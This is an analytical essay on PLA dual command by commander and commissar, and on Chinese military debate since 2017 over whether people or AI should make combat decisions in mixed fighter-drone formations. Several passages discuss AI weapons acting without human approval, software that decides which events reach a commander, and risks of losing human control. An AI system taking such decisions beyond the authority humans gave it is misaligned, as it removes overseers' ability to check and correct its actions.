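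If war itself is the trigger, the commander of Liu's brigade holds this authority from the first day of fighting to the last, and the committee leads by setting the plan beforehand and examining his conduct later. If each use requires an emergency, he must judge every time whether events are urgent enough. A foreign fighter closing on the formation would surely qualify. An unplanned chance to attack a ship that will stay within range for another two hours might not, because the standing committee could meet in that time.

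Yuhan Lim finds it sensible for two people to command when there is time and one when there is not, but thinks the definition of an emergency may be too ambiguous for the switch to work well. The duty to report adds to the difficulty. A commander who acts alone and loses two aircraft must defend his choice before a committee whose secretary he did not consult, so he might reasonably prefer to consult first, even if he loses the opportunity.

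### Party bodies in the air force

Under the published rules, a unit's grade determines what kind of party organization it has, whichever service it belongs to. According to Chen and Chuang, a unit at regimental level or above has a party committee, a battalion has a basic-level committee, and a company has a branch. A flight group (飞行大队), made up of pilots and aircraft under a brigade, normally ranks with a battalion, so it would have a basic-level committee.

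| Level | Party body | Political officer |
|---|---|---|
| Theatre command | Theatre party committee | Political commissar |
| Theatre command air force | Party committee | Political commissar |
| Brigade | Party committee with a standing committee | Political commissar |
| Flight group | Basic-level party committee | Political instructor (教导员) |
| Company-level unit | Party branch | Political director (指导员) |
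| Aircraft in flight | None | None |

Most PLA officers belong to the party, so Liu very probably does too. He attends meetings of a party organisation on the ground and accepts its discipline. Once he is in the air, he follows the committee's decision as an order and a set of limits, and nobody flying with him can reopen it. An instructor who is also a pilot might fly in the same formation, but only as a pilot, and could not convene a committee over the radio.

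A brigade has two superiors. The air force trains and equips it, while the theatre command directs it in operations. The party therefore had to decide which committee leads which. In an interview translated by CSIS, a Washington research institute, officials of the Central Military Commission explain the party-building regulations of 2020. The regulations treat theatre party committees as a separate type. They also define the leadership relations between theatre committees, service committees and the committees of the services' branches within each theatre, as well as those for units on combat missions and units attached to another formation.

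The officials did not say what those relations are. If a brigade from one theatre sent a squadron of drones to reinforce another, outsiders could not tell from the interview which committee would review the plan. This matters in practice because a mixed formation may well include aircraft from different units, each with its own committee and commissar.

### What changed after 2015, and what did not

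Xi Jinping reorganised the upper levels of the PLA. He dissolved the four general departments, which had run the staff, political work, logistics and armaments, and moved their functions into the Central Military Commission. Five theatre commands replaced seven military regions. Pan Chin-chang (2016), a retired Taiwanese colonel, describes two resulting chains, an operational one from the Commission through the theatres to the troops and an administrative one through the services. The heads of the services, including the air force, lost the power to command their forces in war.

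The General Political Department, once a power in its own right, became a staff department of the Commission. Xi also took discipline inspection and the military courts and prosecutors away from the political officers and had them report separately to him. Chen and Chuang see this as a remedy for a system in which the same people had taken part in the army's affairs and policed them. They recall that Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, reportedly told the visiting American defence secretary in January 2011 that he had not known about the J-20's test flight, which took place during the visit. Hu may have been pretending, but if he was telling the truth, the party's leader did not know what his air force was doing, even with a party committee at every level beneath him.

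Xi responded by strengthening the chairman's authority more than the committees'. Under the chairman responsibility system (军委主席负责制), major PLA organisations must report all important matters to the chairman and leave all major issues to his decision. The officials in the 2020 interview placed this system above every other part of the party's leadership over the army. Brigades are now led collectively but the PLA as a whole is led by one man, so a committee voting on a sensitive operation has good reason to consider what the chairman would want.

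Jaehwan Lim's *Solving What Principal-Agent Problem?* finds that the overhaul of the command structure left the party committees and commissars almost unchanged. Lim argues that Xi dealt with the excessive delegation of power to the generals but made little progress on supervising them, because Xi wanted personal control more than a stronger institution. Lim thinks this has weakened the party's hold on the army. His conclusion treats the party and its leader as separate, which Chinese officials refuse to do.

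Political officers have become more like other officers. Wirth (2025) observes in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* that commissars were once civilian overseers from outside the PLA, which now recruits them from its own ranks. Some officers also move between political and command careers. Yuhan Lim cites an analysis of past air force commissars, five of whom had held senior commands before taking the post and three of whom later became commander of the air force. The navy has required its commissars to study operations and pass examinations, and since mid-2018 it has let them serve as "mission commanders", a title previously reserved for military commanders.

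### Does the system slow and split command?

Chinese officers have criticised dual command in print. In May 1989, a journal on political work published an article by Li Dexin comparing it with command by one officer. Chen quotes the complaint that under dual command some people decide without being responsible, while others are responsible without deciding. He also reports criticism that "unified" leadership lets committees take over everything, that "collective" leadership turns into one man's monologue, and that some commissars place themselves above the committee. Political officers also worried about their role in wartime. Yang Ting wrote in 2003, in the journal of a PLA political college in Nanjing, that they might be unable to help, get a word in or keep up.

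Foreign critics concentrate on speed and authority. Yuhan Lim, a major in the Singapore Army, summarizes their case before answering it. The critics argue that two leaders take longer to decide than one and, as equals, have no obvious way to resolve a dispute. Subordinates may receive different instructions, or interpret the same ones differently, and may side with one leader against the other. Either leader may go along with a bad idea to keep the peace. A commander who knows a colleague is watching his politics may also avoid risks altogether.

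Yuhan Lim replies that most military decisions are not urgent. Western commanders also consult their staffs and senior sergeants when they have time, and an argument between equals can expose a mistake that a single commander would have made. Written orders reduce the danger of contradictory instructions. He adds that American commanders already accept limits from military lawyers and from diplomats attached to their headquarters, and he sees no reason in principle for them to reject political limits, since war serves a political purpose that somebody has to keep in view.

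The comparison with lawyers is weaker than it looks, because lawyers and diplomats advise a commander who remains in sole command, while a Chinese commissar shares command and usually chairs the body that decides. Yuhan Lim seems to recognise this. He proposes that Western armies have a political officer one rank below the commander, which would keep the advice but give up the equality that defines the Chinese system. His best illustration of the system working well comes from *Operation Red Sea* (2018), a film the Chinese navy co-produced, so it shows how the navy would like the relationship to look. In the scene, a ship's commissar takes the captain aside and reminds him what is politically at stake in protecting the civilians on board, and the captain then decides.

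The Strategist credits dual command with complete political alignment and, ideally, with preventing corruption. But according to Li Nan, Xi's anti-corruption campaign caught as many political officers as military, logistics and armament officers. Li Nan's explanation is that commissars depend on the PLA for promotion, so they do better by reporting their units' successes and covering up failures than by exposing the commanders beside them. This also weakens the case against dual command, since commissars who need their commanders' goodwill are less likely to obstruct them.

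The objection about speed applies mainly to decisions made between the plan and the shot, such as whether to send a second formation, change the target or call off the mission after losses. These take minutes or hours, and the commander has to choose between using the emergency exception and calling another meeting. A brigade committee that approved Liu's patrol on Monday does not slow him down when he meets a hostile fighter on Wednesday, and no serious account of the system has a committee voting on individual missiles. The US Army paper proposes to exploit the delay in these mid-mission decisions by disrupting the committee's deliberations and aggravating tensions between the commander and the commissar. It offers no evidence that this would work, and it acknowledges that the PLA has rules to reduce the delay and is looking at artificial intelligence for the same purpose.

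PLA doctrine prescribes something like mission command, in which a superior states his aim and leaves the method to subordinates. Wirth argues that Xi's concentration of power and insistence on party discipline work against this, because officers at every level get into the habit of passing decisions upwards. Wortzel (2024) asks in the subtitle of *The PLA and Mission Command* whether the party's control is too rigid for the PLA to adopt the idea. If Wirth is right, abolishing the commissars would not solve the problem, since officers afraid of Xi's displeasure would still refer decisions to their superiors. A broader emergency clause would not help much either, because officers would have to be willing to use it.

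Combat offers little evidence for either side, because the PLA has no experience of modern high-intensity war and its small actions at sea do not settle the matter. In March 1988, during the clash with Vietnamese forces at Johnson South Reef, the commissar of the frigate *Yingtan* took the captain's place and directed the fighting. Yuhan Lim cites this to show that a political officer can take over when a commander cannot continue. Having a second officer ready to command is an advantage, but the episode does not show how shared command works in battle, because only one man was giving the orders.

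## Should people or machines decide? The dispute since 2017

On 18 October 2017 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's 19th Congress that the PLA would speed up "military intelligentization", the use of AI throughout the armed forces. That made AI a goal for every commander and commissar, but it left officers to argue about what a machine may decide. Six weeks later the party's news website published one answer, Zhang Fengpo's 军事智能要突出人的作用 ("Military AI Must Bring Out the Role of People"). Hsieh Yu-lin's 2020 survey of PLA writing, *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示*, published in a Taiwanese air force journal, cites Zhang's article alongside dozens of other Chinese articles.

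Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey for CNA covers 52 articles published from the day of Xi's speech onwards, found by searching for "intelligentised warfare" and "military intelligentisation". PLA Daily supplied 69 per cent of the sample, and researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences wrote more than a quarter of it. Teams of people and machines came up in 34 articles. Pollpeter and Kerrigan do not count how many authors took each side on whether people or machines should prevail. They write only that "most" favour people and "a minority" expect machines to take over.

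Like earlier users of Mao's slogan, these writers seldom make clear whether they mean that people will keep making the decisions, that they should, or only that they will stay involved in some way, as designers, planners or repairers. Many of their arguments prove only the last claim.

### The case for people

One defence of human primacy is that people still have to invent, build and manage even the most advanced weapons, as Shi Xiaogang wrote in *China Social Sciences Today* in July 2018 and Wang Yang and Zuo Wentao wrote in PLA Daily in June 2020. Like Mao's slogan, this is true of every weapon, so it shows only that people are involved. Wang and Zuo went further, writing that technology never turns into tactics by itself and that the ethics of war require human control of AI. But in their account people make the weapons, plan the operation and devise the tactics, and may take no direct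 part in the fighting, so an air force could satisfy all of this and still let its drones fire without human approval.

Li Dapeng in *China Youth Daily* in May 2019 and Ma Rongsheng in the party journal *Seeking Truth* that July argued that war remains a conflict between people, in which each side tries to influence a human enemy. This is a reason to leave some decisions to people, because predicting how an enemy government will react to a strike means judging other people. Such predictions matter most when a state starts, widens or ends a war. The argument is of little use to Liu when he is flying over the sea and his drone has found another drone.

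The argument from creativity bears more directly on who should decide. "Intelligentised Warfare Will Not Let People Walk Away", an essay from autumn 2019 that CNA attributes to Li Xu and Iida to Chu Li, makes this argument most fully. It treats war as both an art and a science, and argues that machines may be better at the science but commanders are better at reading an opponent, exploiting an opening and acting unpredictably. It cites the PLA's history of defeating stronger enemies through flexible strategy, which it argues no machine could imitate. Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces argues similarly in a PLA Daily article of April 2019, summarised by Iida. He regards big data and deep learning as products of human wisdom and holds that people remain central to the OODA loop.

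This argument, like Mao's about human planning, depends on a claim about abilities that evidence can overturn. Hsieh reports that an AI program called CASIA-Prophet 1.0 won two wargaming contests against human opponents in September and December 2017. Luo Fengqi and Wang Chunfu both made the familiar objection in PLA Daily that combat is less certain than a game, but they limited it to current technology. With that limit, the argument supports leaving decisions to people for now and reconsidering after each improvement in the technology. It also covers fewer decisions than its defenders suggest, because not every decision requires creativity. A person may be better than software at inventing a feint but worse at noticing that a radar track belongs to a missile.

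Ma Rongsheng added that political belief, heroism and daring can let a weaker force defeat a stronger one. This fits Mao's account of a mobilised people but applies poorly to drones, which have no morale. Pollpeter and Kerrigan conclude that wide use of autonomous weapons could reduce the value of political indoctrination, which the PLA has long counted among its advantages.

The 2019 essayist is also one of the few authors who say plainly what people should do. He wants commanders at every level to make decisions and issue orders themselves, and calls total machine autonomy "a disaster for the whole human race". Yet he accepts that autonomous systems may one day not need human control, and says people should choose when and how to use them. A commander who released a swarm and left it to find its own targets would arguably be following that rule.

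Only one article in CNA's survey takes the stricter position that people should control autonomous weapons throughout the OODA loop. CNA's footnote cites a book chapter on Chinese migrants, evidently by mistake, but the description matches Iida's summary of Wang Ronghui's article.

### Who answers for the machine

Accountability is a reason for people to make the decisions even if machines are cleverer. In *China Social Sciences Today* in July 2018, Zhao Yun and Zhang Huang listed everyone who might have to answer for what an autonomous weapon does: its controller, the arms dealer, the programmer, the buyer, the field commander, the maintenance crew and even the weapon itself. In April 2020 Wu Jiaxi and Qiao Pu warned on the PLA's news website that spreading responsibility so widely could dilute everyone's sense of guilt.

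Chen Cong had already proposed in January 2018 that responsibility should depend on how AI is used. Where AI only supplies data and forecasts, the commander would be responsible. Where people decide as part of a human-machine team, they would answer for their own errors. Where a system has to react too fast for anyone to take part, as in air defence, the developer would be liable.

Under Chen Cong's scheme, someone is always responsible, even for a shot that nobody chose. Accountability therefore requires a rule that names the responsible person beforehand, but it doesn't by itself require a person to approve each shot. Supporters of human approval can object that a developer may be unable to foresee the circumstances in which his software fires, so punishing him would be unjust. That is a fair objection, but it shifts responsibility to the commander who chose to send the weapon out, and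 he too may have made his choice hours before the shot.

The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, reprinted from the *South China Morning Post*, describes a PLA Daily article of 31 December 2024. The article argued that AI lacks self-awareness, works within the limits of its algorithms, and can neither reflect on its actions nor take responsibility for them. It preferred that "humans plan and AI executes". Machines would analyse data and suggest actions, and commanders would take the final decisions, partly to guard against errors by a "black box", a system whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

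Human approval offers less protection than it seems to. An officer who cannot see why a program has labelled an aircraft hostile can catch a mistake only if he has other information and the time to use it. Otherwise his approval does not check the program's judgement. The opacity of software is a reason to test it hard, limit where it operates, or not use it at all, but it is a reason to require human approval only where the human can check the software's output.

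The phrase about planning and executing is also imprecise. If a commander approves a plan to clear an area of enemy aircraft and drones carry it out, a drone may make the final decision to fire each missile. The author apparently did not mean that, since he added that even autonomous missile defence typically relies on human operators for the final decision. But air defence is where Chen Cong expected people to drop out of the decision, and where Yuan Yun and his colleagues wanted them to. Some existing systems, including the American Patriot, have a mode in which they engage targets without waiting for an operator.

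China's diplomats have committed to less than the newspaper's author recommended. China's April 2018 position paper to the United Nations showed interest in banning only "fully autonomous" lethal weapons, meaning those with no human control at all. Pollpeter and Kerrigan conclude that the vast majority of semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons would remain legal under such a ban. Some Chinese authors wanted to go further. In PLA Daily in October 2019, for example, Yuan Yi proposed that one major power be the first to promise not to develop highly automated weapons or use them offensively. He did not name the power.

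### The case for machines

Those who expect machines to take over cite the speed and complexity of future war. Dong Jianmin wrote in June 2019 that the human brain would no longer be able to take in a rapidly changing battlefield, although he kept human commanders in the chain. Chai Shan, in PLA Daily the same month, thought AI would run the OODA loop so quickly and so well that it would replace people in it. Li Minghai, drawing on AlphaGo, expected neural networks' ability to improve themselves to take people "out of the loop" and reverse the present roles, so that people would support the decisions of machines. He Lei wrote in August 2019 that autonomous systems would replace people wherever they could. In December Chen Xiaonan and Cong Hanwen predicted weapons that would coordinate operations, set the pace of battle and make decisions on their own.

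These authors form less of a camp than the list suggests, because some of their articles support both sides of the dispute. CNA's footnotes cite Li Minghai's article as evidence both that people will leave the loop and that machines cannot replace human ingenuity. They also cite Chai Shan's and He Lei's articles on both sides. Perhaps the authors thought people superior today but not forever. Or an officer who predicts the end of human command in the Central Military Commission's newspaper may feel obliged to affirm the decisive role of people in the same essay.

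Everyone agrees with He Lei that machines will replace people where they can, and the disagreement is over where that is. Chai Shan predicts that competition will push both sides towards automation, because if two equal forces meet and only one waits for human approval, that force may lose. This explains why armies may feel compelled to automate, but it doesn't show that machines will make good choices. A program can misidentify an airliner as quickly as it can identify one correctly. To argue from speed that machines *should* decide, an author would also have to show that the danger of losing is greater than the danger of fast mistakes, and the articles in CNA's survey don't attempt that comparison.

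On 11 February 2020 PLA Daily published an article in which Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng wrote that informatised operations are war with "man in the loop" (人在回路中), whereas intelligentised operations are war with "data in the loop" (数据在回路中). In the passage that follows, they argued that the contest begins with control of data, and they wanted machines to take over most of the labour of cleaning data, searching for signals and recognising patterns, with people assisting. This is narrower than removing people from decisions, though "data in the loop" could be read that way.

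Li and Zhao still call the algorithms decision aids (辅助决策算法), though they expect them to eventually teach themselves to plan for complex situations. They also want the commander's intentions, the routes and the strike plan loaded into the weapons, in advance or in real time. People would thus do much less of the clerical work of reconnaissance but would still make the plan. Li and Zhao do not say whether anyone would approve the strike.

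On the same newspaper page, Zhao Guolin and two co-authors wrote about fighting in cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. They treated "man in the loop" as the way such fighting already worked and hoped AI would multiply its benefits, so the newspaper had evidently not adopted Li and Zhao's slogan as its editorial line.

### What the OODA figures measure

PLA Daily (2021) published the most striking figures supporting machine speed on 18 May 2021. Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu gave the length of the OODA cycle in five wars and concluded that war was entering an age of "instant kills" (秒杀).

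| War | Length of the cycle, according to the three authors |
|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | About 3 days |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About 3 hours |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Nearly real time, for drones that both find and strike |

On these figures the cycle became 432 times shorter in twelve years. The paper cites no source for them and does not explain whose cycle they describe. An army runs many such cycles at once. A general may revise a campaign over several days, while a pilot completes a cycle in seconds. Three days is roughly what American staffs in 1991 needed to turn a list of targets into orders for aircrews. Ten minutes makes sense only as the time needed to hit a single newly found target with an aircraft already nearby. The table therefore probably compares a planning cycle with the time it takes to attack one target, and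 much of the drop may come from measuring two different things.

The 2020 entry is of the second kind. In the war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, a drone that carried both a camera and a missile could attack a target it found without sending a message to another aircraft. The figure is the time between finding a target and striking it, not the time either side's commanders took to choose objectives or move their reserves. Azerbaijan's armed drones also had crews on the ground who chose when to fire, so people still made the decision in the fastest cycle on the list.

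The figures support a better argument for automation than the paper's own. As engineers speed up the rest of the cycle, the human decision takes up a larger share of it. If an operator needs 30 seconds to decide, that is about 0.01 per cent of a three-day cycle but 5 per cent of a ten-minute one, and it may be most of the cycle once sensors and weapons are on the same aircraft.

That logic has limits too. According to CNA, Li Minghai, like Wang and Zuo, expected AI to cut decisions from seconds to milliseconds or even nanoseconds. If the two aircraft are closing head-on at 270 metres a second each, cutting a decision from one second to a millisecond means they close about 540 metres less while it is made. Cutting it again to a nanosecond saves about half a metre, which makes no difference to a pilot whose missile still has to fly for many seconds.

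Li Shihua and his colleagues wrote their article as a warning, and its title urges readers to be alert to the new challenges of intelligentised operations. They thought decisions based on experience alone would seem slow given the volume of data, but they did not conclude that commanders should step aside. They expected the demands on commanders to rise, because information would be incomplete, the boundaries of the fight uncertain and the rules of engagement unclear. They sorted intelligent weapons into three types, each leaving more for the weapon to work out than the last: those that follow fixed rules, those that adapt to a commander's intention, and those that regulate their own actions within an operational concept.

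Finally, they wrote that AI is full of black boxes and that the risk grows with a machine's autonomy. If much of the fighting were between uncrewed systems, they argued, the risks would be incalculable and hard to control.

### Strategy for people, tactics for machines

Most Chinese authors take a position between these two. Pollpeter and Kerrigan find that they keep people in command, especially at the strategic level, but accept that human control of machines will be limited at the tactical level. Yuan Yun's group sets out the most careful version in an April 2019 article, giving AI command of fast tactical actions such as air defence and leaving the final say on strategy to people. According to Iida, the group holds that people must control personnel, when combat starts and stops, and any weapon that can cause mass casualties. At the campaign level, between tactics and strategy, commanders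 could hand over part of the planning, task assignment, target selection and resource allocation.

Yuan's group makes exceptions to the tactical rule, saying people should command directly when an action is politically sensitive, has a special objective or takes place in a complex environment. These exceptions could cover so many cases that the rule would rarely apply. An encounter between a Chinese formation and foreign aircraft near Taiwan would be politically sensitive almost by definition, and a crowded sky with heavy jamming is a complex environment. Read strictly, the scheme lets machines decide only the clearest cases, such as a missile heading for a ship in a war that has already begun.

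The three levels are also hard to keep apart in a crisis. Yuan's group leaves the start of combat to people, but one drone's shot at one aircraft can start combat, so whoever controls that shot controls a strategic decision. A workable division would have to sort decisions by their consequences as well as by the rank of the headquarters that usually makes them. The exception for political sensitivity suggests that the group saw the problem, but somebody must still recognise that a case is sensitive before the machine acts.

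Other authors divide the decisions differently. An article that CNA attributes to Wei Dong and Kai Gao (June 2019) leaves the deployment of forces, the choice of targets, the missions and the definition of success to people, while the weapons carry out reconnaissance, strikes and damage assessment by themselves. Fu Wanjuan, Yang Wenzhe and Xu Chunlei, writing in PLA Daily on 14 January 2020, leave more to the machines. They write that people influence the weapons by setting goals and supplying software and data, and the machines do the rest. Their article lists what intelligentised warfare would not change, and Hsieh reports that the list includes the principle that people decide the outcome of wars. That principle is compatible with almost any degree of automation if programming counts as deciding.

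A week later Yang and Xu published a companion article, this time with Hu Jianwen, on what *would* change. They wrote that command systems in informatised warfare are external tools of the commander's brain. In the next stage, they predicted, these systems would become an extension of it, a "command brain" (指挥大脑) in which person and machine merge, and joint human-machine decisions would be the main form of command. Li Minghai also forecast a "cloud brain", a network that would link dispersed units, gather their information, direct their resources and rebuild itself after a cyberattack.

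Iida finds that the idea of joint decision-making is widespread among PLA authors but that its meaning is unsettled. Chinese authors have not agreed on a name for it, and Iida lists 人机共同决策 (joint decision-making), 人机混合决定 (mixed decisions) and 人机共同决定 (joint decisions). He sees a firmly rooted view that people should make the final decision at the higher levels, but no consensus about how people and machines should divide the work.

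The articles he summarises also leave out what happens when the human and the machine disagree on a joint decision. A commander and a commissar who disagree can at least put the matter to a committee vote. The word "joint" covers both a program that advises an officer and one that acts unless the officer objects in time.

In Hsieh's summary of the PLA's preferred division of labour, people should lead and machines assist, much as in Li Minghai's. Hsieh's example of a raid shows how easily an assisting machine can end up making decisions. An intelligent weapon secretly approaches a target, watches it and strikes it. If the target is unsuitable for a direct attack, the weapon reports to the command centre and guides other forces in. The weapon therefore judges whether the target is suitable before it reports.

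*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American research institute RAND, suggests dividing work between people and machines by steps of the OODA loop instead of by levels of war. Existing AI is well suited to observing and orienting, such as finding and classifying possible targets. Deciding and acting may require a robust model of the world, including cause and effect and ethical risk, which current systems lack. Software could then help at every level of war, including the strategic one, as long as it describes the situation and people choose what to do. People would also stay involved in many of the tactical decisions that Yuan's group wanted to hand over, though Wang and colleagues accept that some targeting choices are clear enough for current systems.

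### The risks named in May 2020

On 7 May 2020 PLA Daily published a short article by Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei on controlling the risks of military AI. They described an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which states take steps they know to be dangerous, because no great power dares to fall behind even though the technology is not yet strong enough for anyone to guarantee its reliability. They also argued that better engineering in one country would not prevent AI systems deployed by several armies on the same battlefield from interacting and making one another more fragile. Each army will also try to break into the others' systems or feed them poisoned data.

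They worried most directly about autonomy, because human supervision might weaken greatly or disappear at every level from tactics to strategic decisions. They imagined an automated war in which, as soon as fighting began, AI identified targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers and planned fast, precise strikes against them. The opponent would have less time to respond, so each side would have a stronger reason to strike first. A machine's misjudgement in a strategic decision could be devastating.

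Xu and Yang added that cheap drones and low casualties would make wars easier to start, and that an opponent might mistake a reconnaissance drone for an attack. They expected military AI to spread to terrorists and to be hard to track, because it is largely software and civilian firms keep improving it.

Xu and Yang ask what happens when both sides have a shorter cycle, whereas writers who favour machines count it as an advantage to the side that has it. In their survey for CNA, Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no discussion in their sample of how first strikes with autonomous weapons might escalate a war, although several of the writers they sampled praised such strikes. Xu and Yang discussed almost exactly that during the period the survey covers, in the newspaper that supplied most of the sample. The search terms probably missed their article, which suggests some caution about other gaps the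 survey reports.

Two more articles on the same page defend a human role. Li Jiyong, writing about the infantry, said it was beyond doubt that the leading role of people becomes more prominent as technology advances, but gave no reason. Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang argued that wargames had become less useful as computers took over from people, because a program can handle only what its designers anticipated. They wanted computers to calculate routine matters such as movement and energy consumption, and people to handle command decisions and damage.

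Their historical examples of successful pre-computer games include Japan's rehearsals for Pearl Harbor and Midway. Midway is an awkward choice. By the usual account, Japan lost two carriers in the game, and a senior officer overruled the umpire and refloated one of them. Human control made the game flexible, but it also let the officer dismiss the game's warning.

### Has opinion moved?

No two surveys cover the same question and the same kind of text, so comparisons across years can only be rough. About 370 articles on military theory published in PLA Daily in 2023 show expectations mainly in four areas: battlefield awareness, command decisions, uncrewed weapons and operations against an enemy's thinking. They also mention training, logistics and weapons development. The risks they list include unreliable or biased data, malfunction, enemy manipulation, legal and ethical problems, unintended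 escalation and loss of human control. Xu and Yang had named most of these risks three years earlier. Both the worries and the enthusiasm had lasted, and writers in 2023 still hoped that AI would let an army design the terms of a future war instead of reacting to them.

Wang and colleagues covered a later period and a different genre, compiling more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 academic journals with links to the PLA, along with newspaper articles and officers' public statements. They acknowledge that such journals may not reflect what units do. Engineers and operational researchers write much of this material, and its main subject is how AI can speed up the "kill chain" (杀伤链), the steps from finding a target to destroying it.

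They also found little attention to escalation or to AI that escapes control. This must partly reflect the genre, because an engineer writing about tracking radar targets has no reason to discuss nuclear stability. Wang and colleagues do quote warnings about lower thresholds for war from three researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, but these concern weapons in the hands of a "hegemonic country", a usual Chinese way of referring to the United States. Xu and Yang had feared that the threshold would fall for both sides.

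The published answer to who should decide has changed little. In 2024 Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College and a co-author wrote that a model cannot take responsibility for what it does, so its users must ask the right questions, understand its limits and establish who is accountable. A 2025 PLA Daily article compared AI to a violin that depends on its player. Both texts, like the article of 31 December 2024, leave the final decision, or at least the responsibility, with people. None of the recent texts that Wang and colleagues describe contains a prediction like Li Minghai's that machines will make strategic decisions alone. Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden in Peru in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

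The amount that happens between the commander's plan and the shot has changed. In 2025 Gao and Chen, two officers of an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, proposed a model that works like a taxi or delivery service. Headquarters would issue a list of targets in real time instead of assigning each target to a particular weapon in advance. The software would compare the available weapons, assign the strikes and close the kill chain on its own. People may well compile the list, but this is unclear from the passage that Wang and colleagues quote. Once the list is issued, the officers who now match weapons to targets would have no role. An author could agree with all of the 2024 article on human judgement and still accept this scheme by counting the list as the final decision.

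Wang and colleagues found several reports of PLA units using AI in warehouses, supply and training. For faster OODA loops and groups of AI systems that cooperate in combat, they found only conceptual discussion and no published results. Secrecy may explain part of the difference, since a newspaper can show an automated warehouse more freely than a targeting system. But the articles that describe machine speed as already achieved have so far offered little evidence from the PLA itself.

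## Who decides inside a formation of fighters and drones: Chinese concepts since 2022

Chinese writers on air combat often use the slogan that formations are moving from "manned primary, unmanned auxiliary" to the reverse. The slogan does not define "primary." The formation that Liu Qihong imagined, a J-20 with four drones, already has more uncrewed aircraft than crewed ones, and if the drones carried most of the missiles, they might also do most of the shooting. Liu could still be the only person giving orders. A formation can therefore become "unmanned primary" in numbers and firepower without any change in who decides.

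Chinese specialists' reasons for using more drones have little to do with decision-making. Ditter (2025), in *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare*, found that writers in the PLA and the defence industry expect drones to supplement and even replace many crewed platforms. They write that drones keep soldiers out of the most dangerous operations, small and medium-sized ones cost less, operators are easier to train, and weaker armed forces can use them against stronger ones. An officer could accept all of these reasons and still insist that a person choose every target.

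Spending doesn't suggest that crewed aircraft will soon become auxiliaries to drones either. Ditter quotes a financial report on a Chinese drone maker that forecast growth in military demand for drones from about 6 billion yuan in 2023 to more than 10 billion (US$1.4 billion) a year by the end of the 2021–2025 plan. The forecast assumes that China spends the same share of its defence budget on drones as the United States, about 0.4 per cent, so the figures are little better than a guess.

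The air force also came to the subject late. In a chapter on the air war that China expects, Moriki Aida of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies found that a 2009 PLA doctrinal text on building the air force does not mention drones where it explains the service's strategy. He concluded that the PLA did not yet have a concrete idea of how to use them in operations.

A 2023 Chinese scheme is more informative than the slogan because it describes control, which it divides into three stages: human-operated, human-machine coordinated and autonomous. In the first stage a person directs the drone's actions, and in the last the drone completes its task alone. The middle stage is broad, since the pilot could be either in the loop or on the loop.

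Chai Shan, writing in September 2025, expects "limited autonomous" combat under crewed command first and machine-led combat eventually. Chai had predicted in PLA Daily in 2019 that AI would replace people in the OODA loop, so the newer forecast adds an intermediate stage. "Limited" could refer to the area in which a drone operates, the time it has, the kinds of target it may attack or the actions it may take. A drone confined to a small area but allowed to attack anything there has more freedom to use its weapons than one that can fly widely but needs permission for each attack.

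Chai also gave a reason for sending drones ahead, whoever commands them, in a PLA Daily article of May 2022 that Aida summarises. The article appeared soon after Russia had failed to win control of the air over Ukraine. Chai thought the era of absolute control was over, because modern aircraft and ground-based missiles had broken the sky into layers that each side contests separately. An air force would have to win control through repeated operations instead of all at once. If that is right, a crewed fighter can seldom count on safe air in front of it. But Aida reads such articles as partly meant to assure the troops that the PLA's existing plans for joint operations were correct.

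### How much autonomy a drone needs

Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong, of the National Defence University's Joint Operations College, wrote about uncrewed forces on land and in the air in PLA Daily on 20 April 2023. They treated teaming as a problem of balance, in which an army has to match the abilities of its crewed and uncrewed machines, decide how much people should intervene and how much software should help, and choose a degree of cooperation that suits the mission.

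Chinese military writers began by admitting that drones are not yet good partners for fighters. Uncrewed systems have developed separately from crewed ones, and most lack the performance for fast, hard-fought combat. A drone that accompanies a fighter needs similar speed, ceiling and tolerance of hard manoeuvres, as well as the endurance and range that drones usually have. Performance also affects who controls the drone, because one that cannot keep up may leave its pilot's radio range, and control then passes to someone else or is lost.

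Zhao and Lü set a modest minimum for autonomy. The drone receives a starting state, an end state and constraints on what happens in between. Within these limits, it should keep its place in the formation, avoid threats and carry out the crewed aircraft's instructions "relatively autonomously". They argue that people aboard the crewed aircraft can't control everything by hand when the battle changes quickly, and that current drones are not autonomous enough to relieve them. How much autonomy a drone needs depends on the type of formation and how closely its members cooperate.

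This is autonomy in how a drone does a job that the aircrew has chosen. The distinction between choosing the job and choosing how to do it works well if the instruction is narrow. For example, a drone told to photograph a ship chooses its route. But if the instruction is to suppress the air defences in a sector, the drone chooses which radars to attack and in what order, so it makes many of the decisions that a pilot normally would.

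The two authors worried most about overloading the leader of a mixed formation, who must fly his own aircraft, settle the plan and keep revising it, assign tasks, and correct drones that depart from the plan. They warned that the strain of doing all this by hand could throw the formation into disorder and cause the mission to fail. They proposed a program in the crewed aircraft that would assess threats, draft plans, revise them as threats change and suggest decisions, so that the leader could concentrate on high-level decisions and on "confirming key events" (关键事件确认). A second program would interpret his instructions, translate them into tasks that drones can read, and send each task to the right drone.

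Such software would have more influence than Zhao and Lü acknowledge. Their example is a foreign system that lets an air mission commander manage several drones and notifies him when the mission reaches a key decision point. The description fits SCORCH, a US Army project. A commander who waits for such notices confirms only what the software sends him. If it classes a contact as routine, he may never hear about it. His authority over "key events" therefore depends on how an engineer or staff officer defined them beforehand.

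Translating orders into drone tasks raises a similar difficulty. Suppose Liu tells the drones to "keep that aircraft away from the tanker". The software could turn this into a shadowing task, a jamming task or an attack. He needs to see which one it chose before the drones act, which uses up some of the time the software saved. Zhao and Lü also want the system to shift work between crewed and uncrewed aircraft as the battle changes. The system might then give the drones more decisions because their commander is busy, and he might be too busy to notice.

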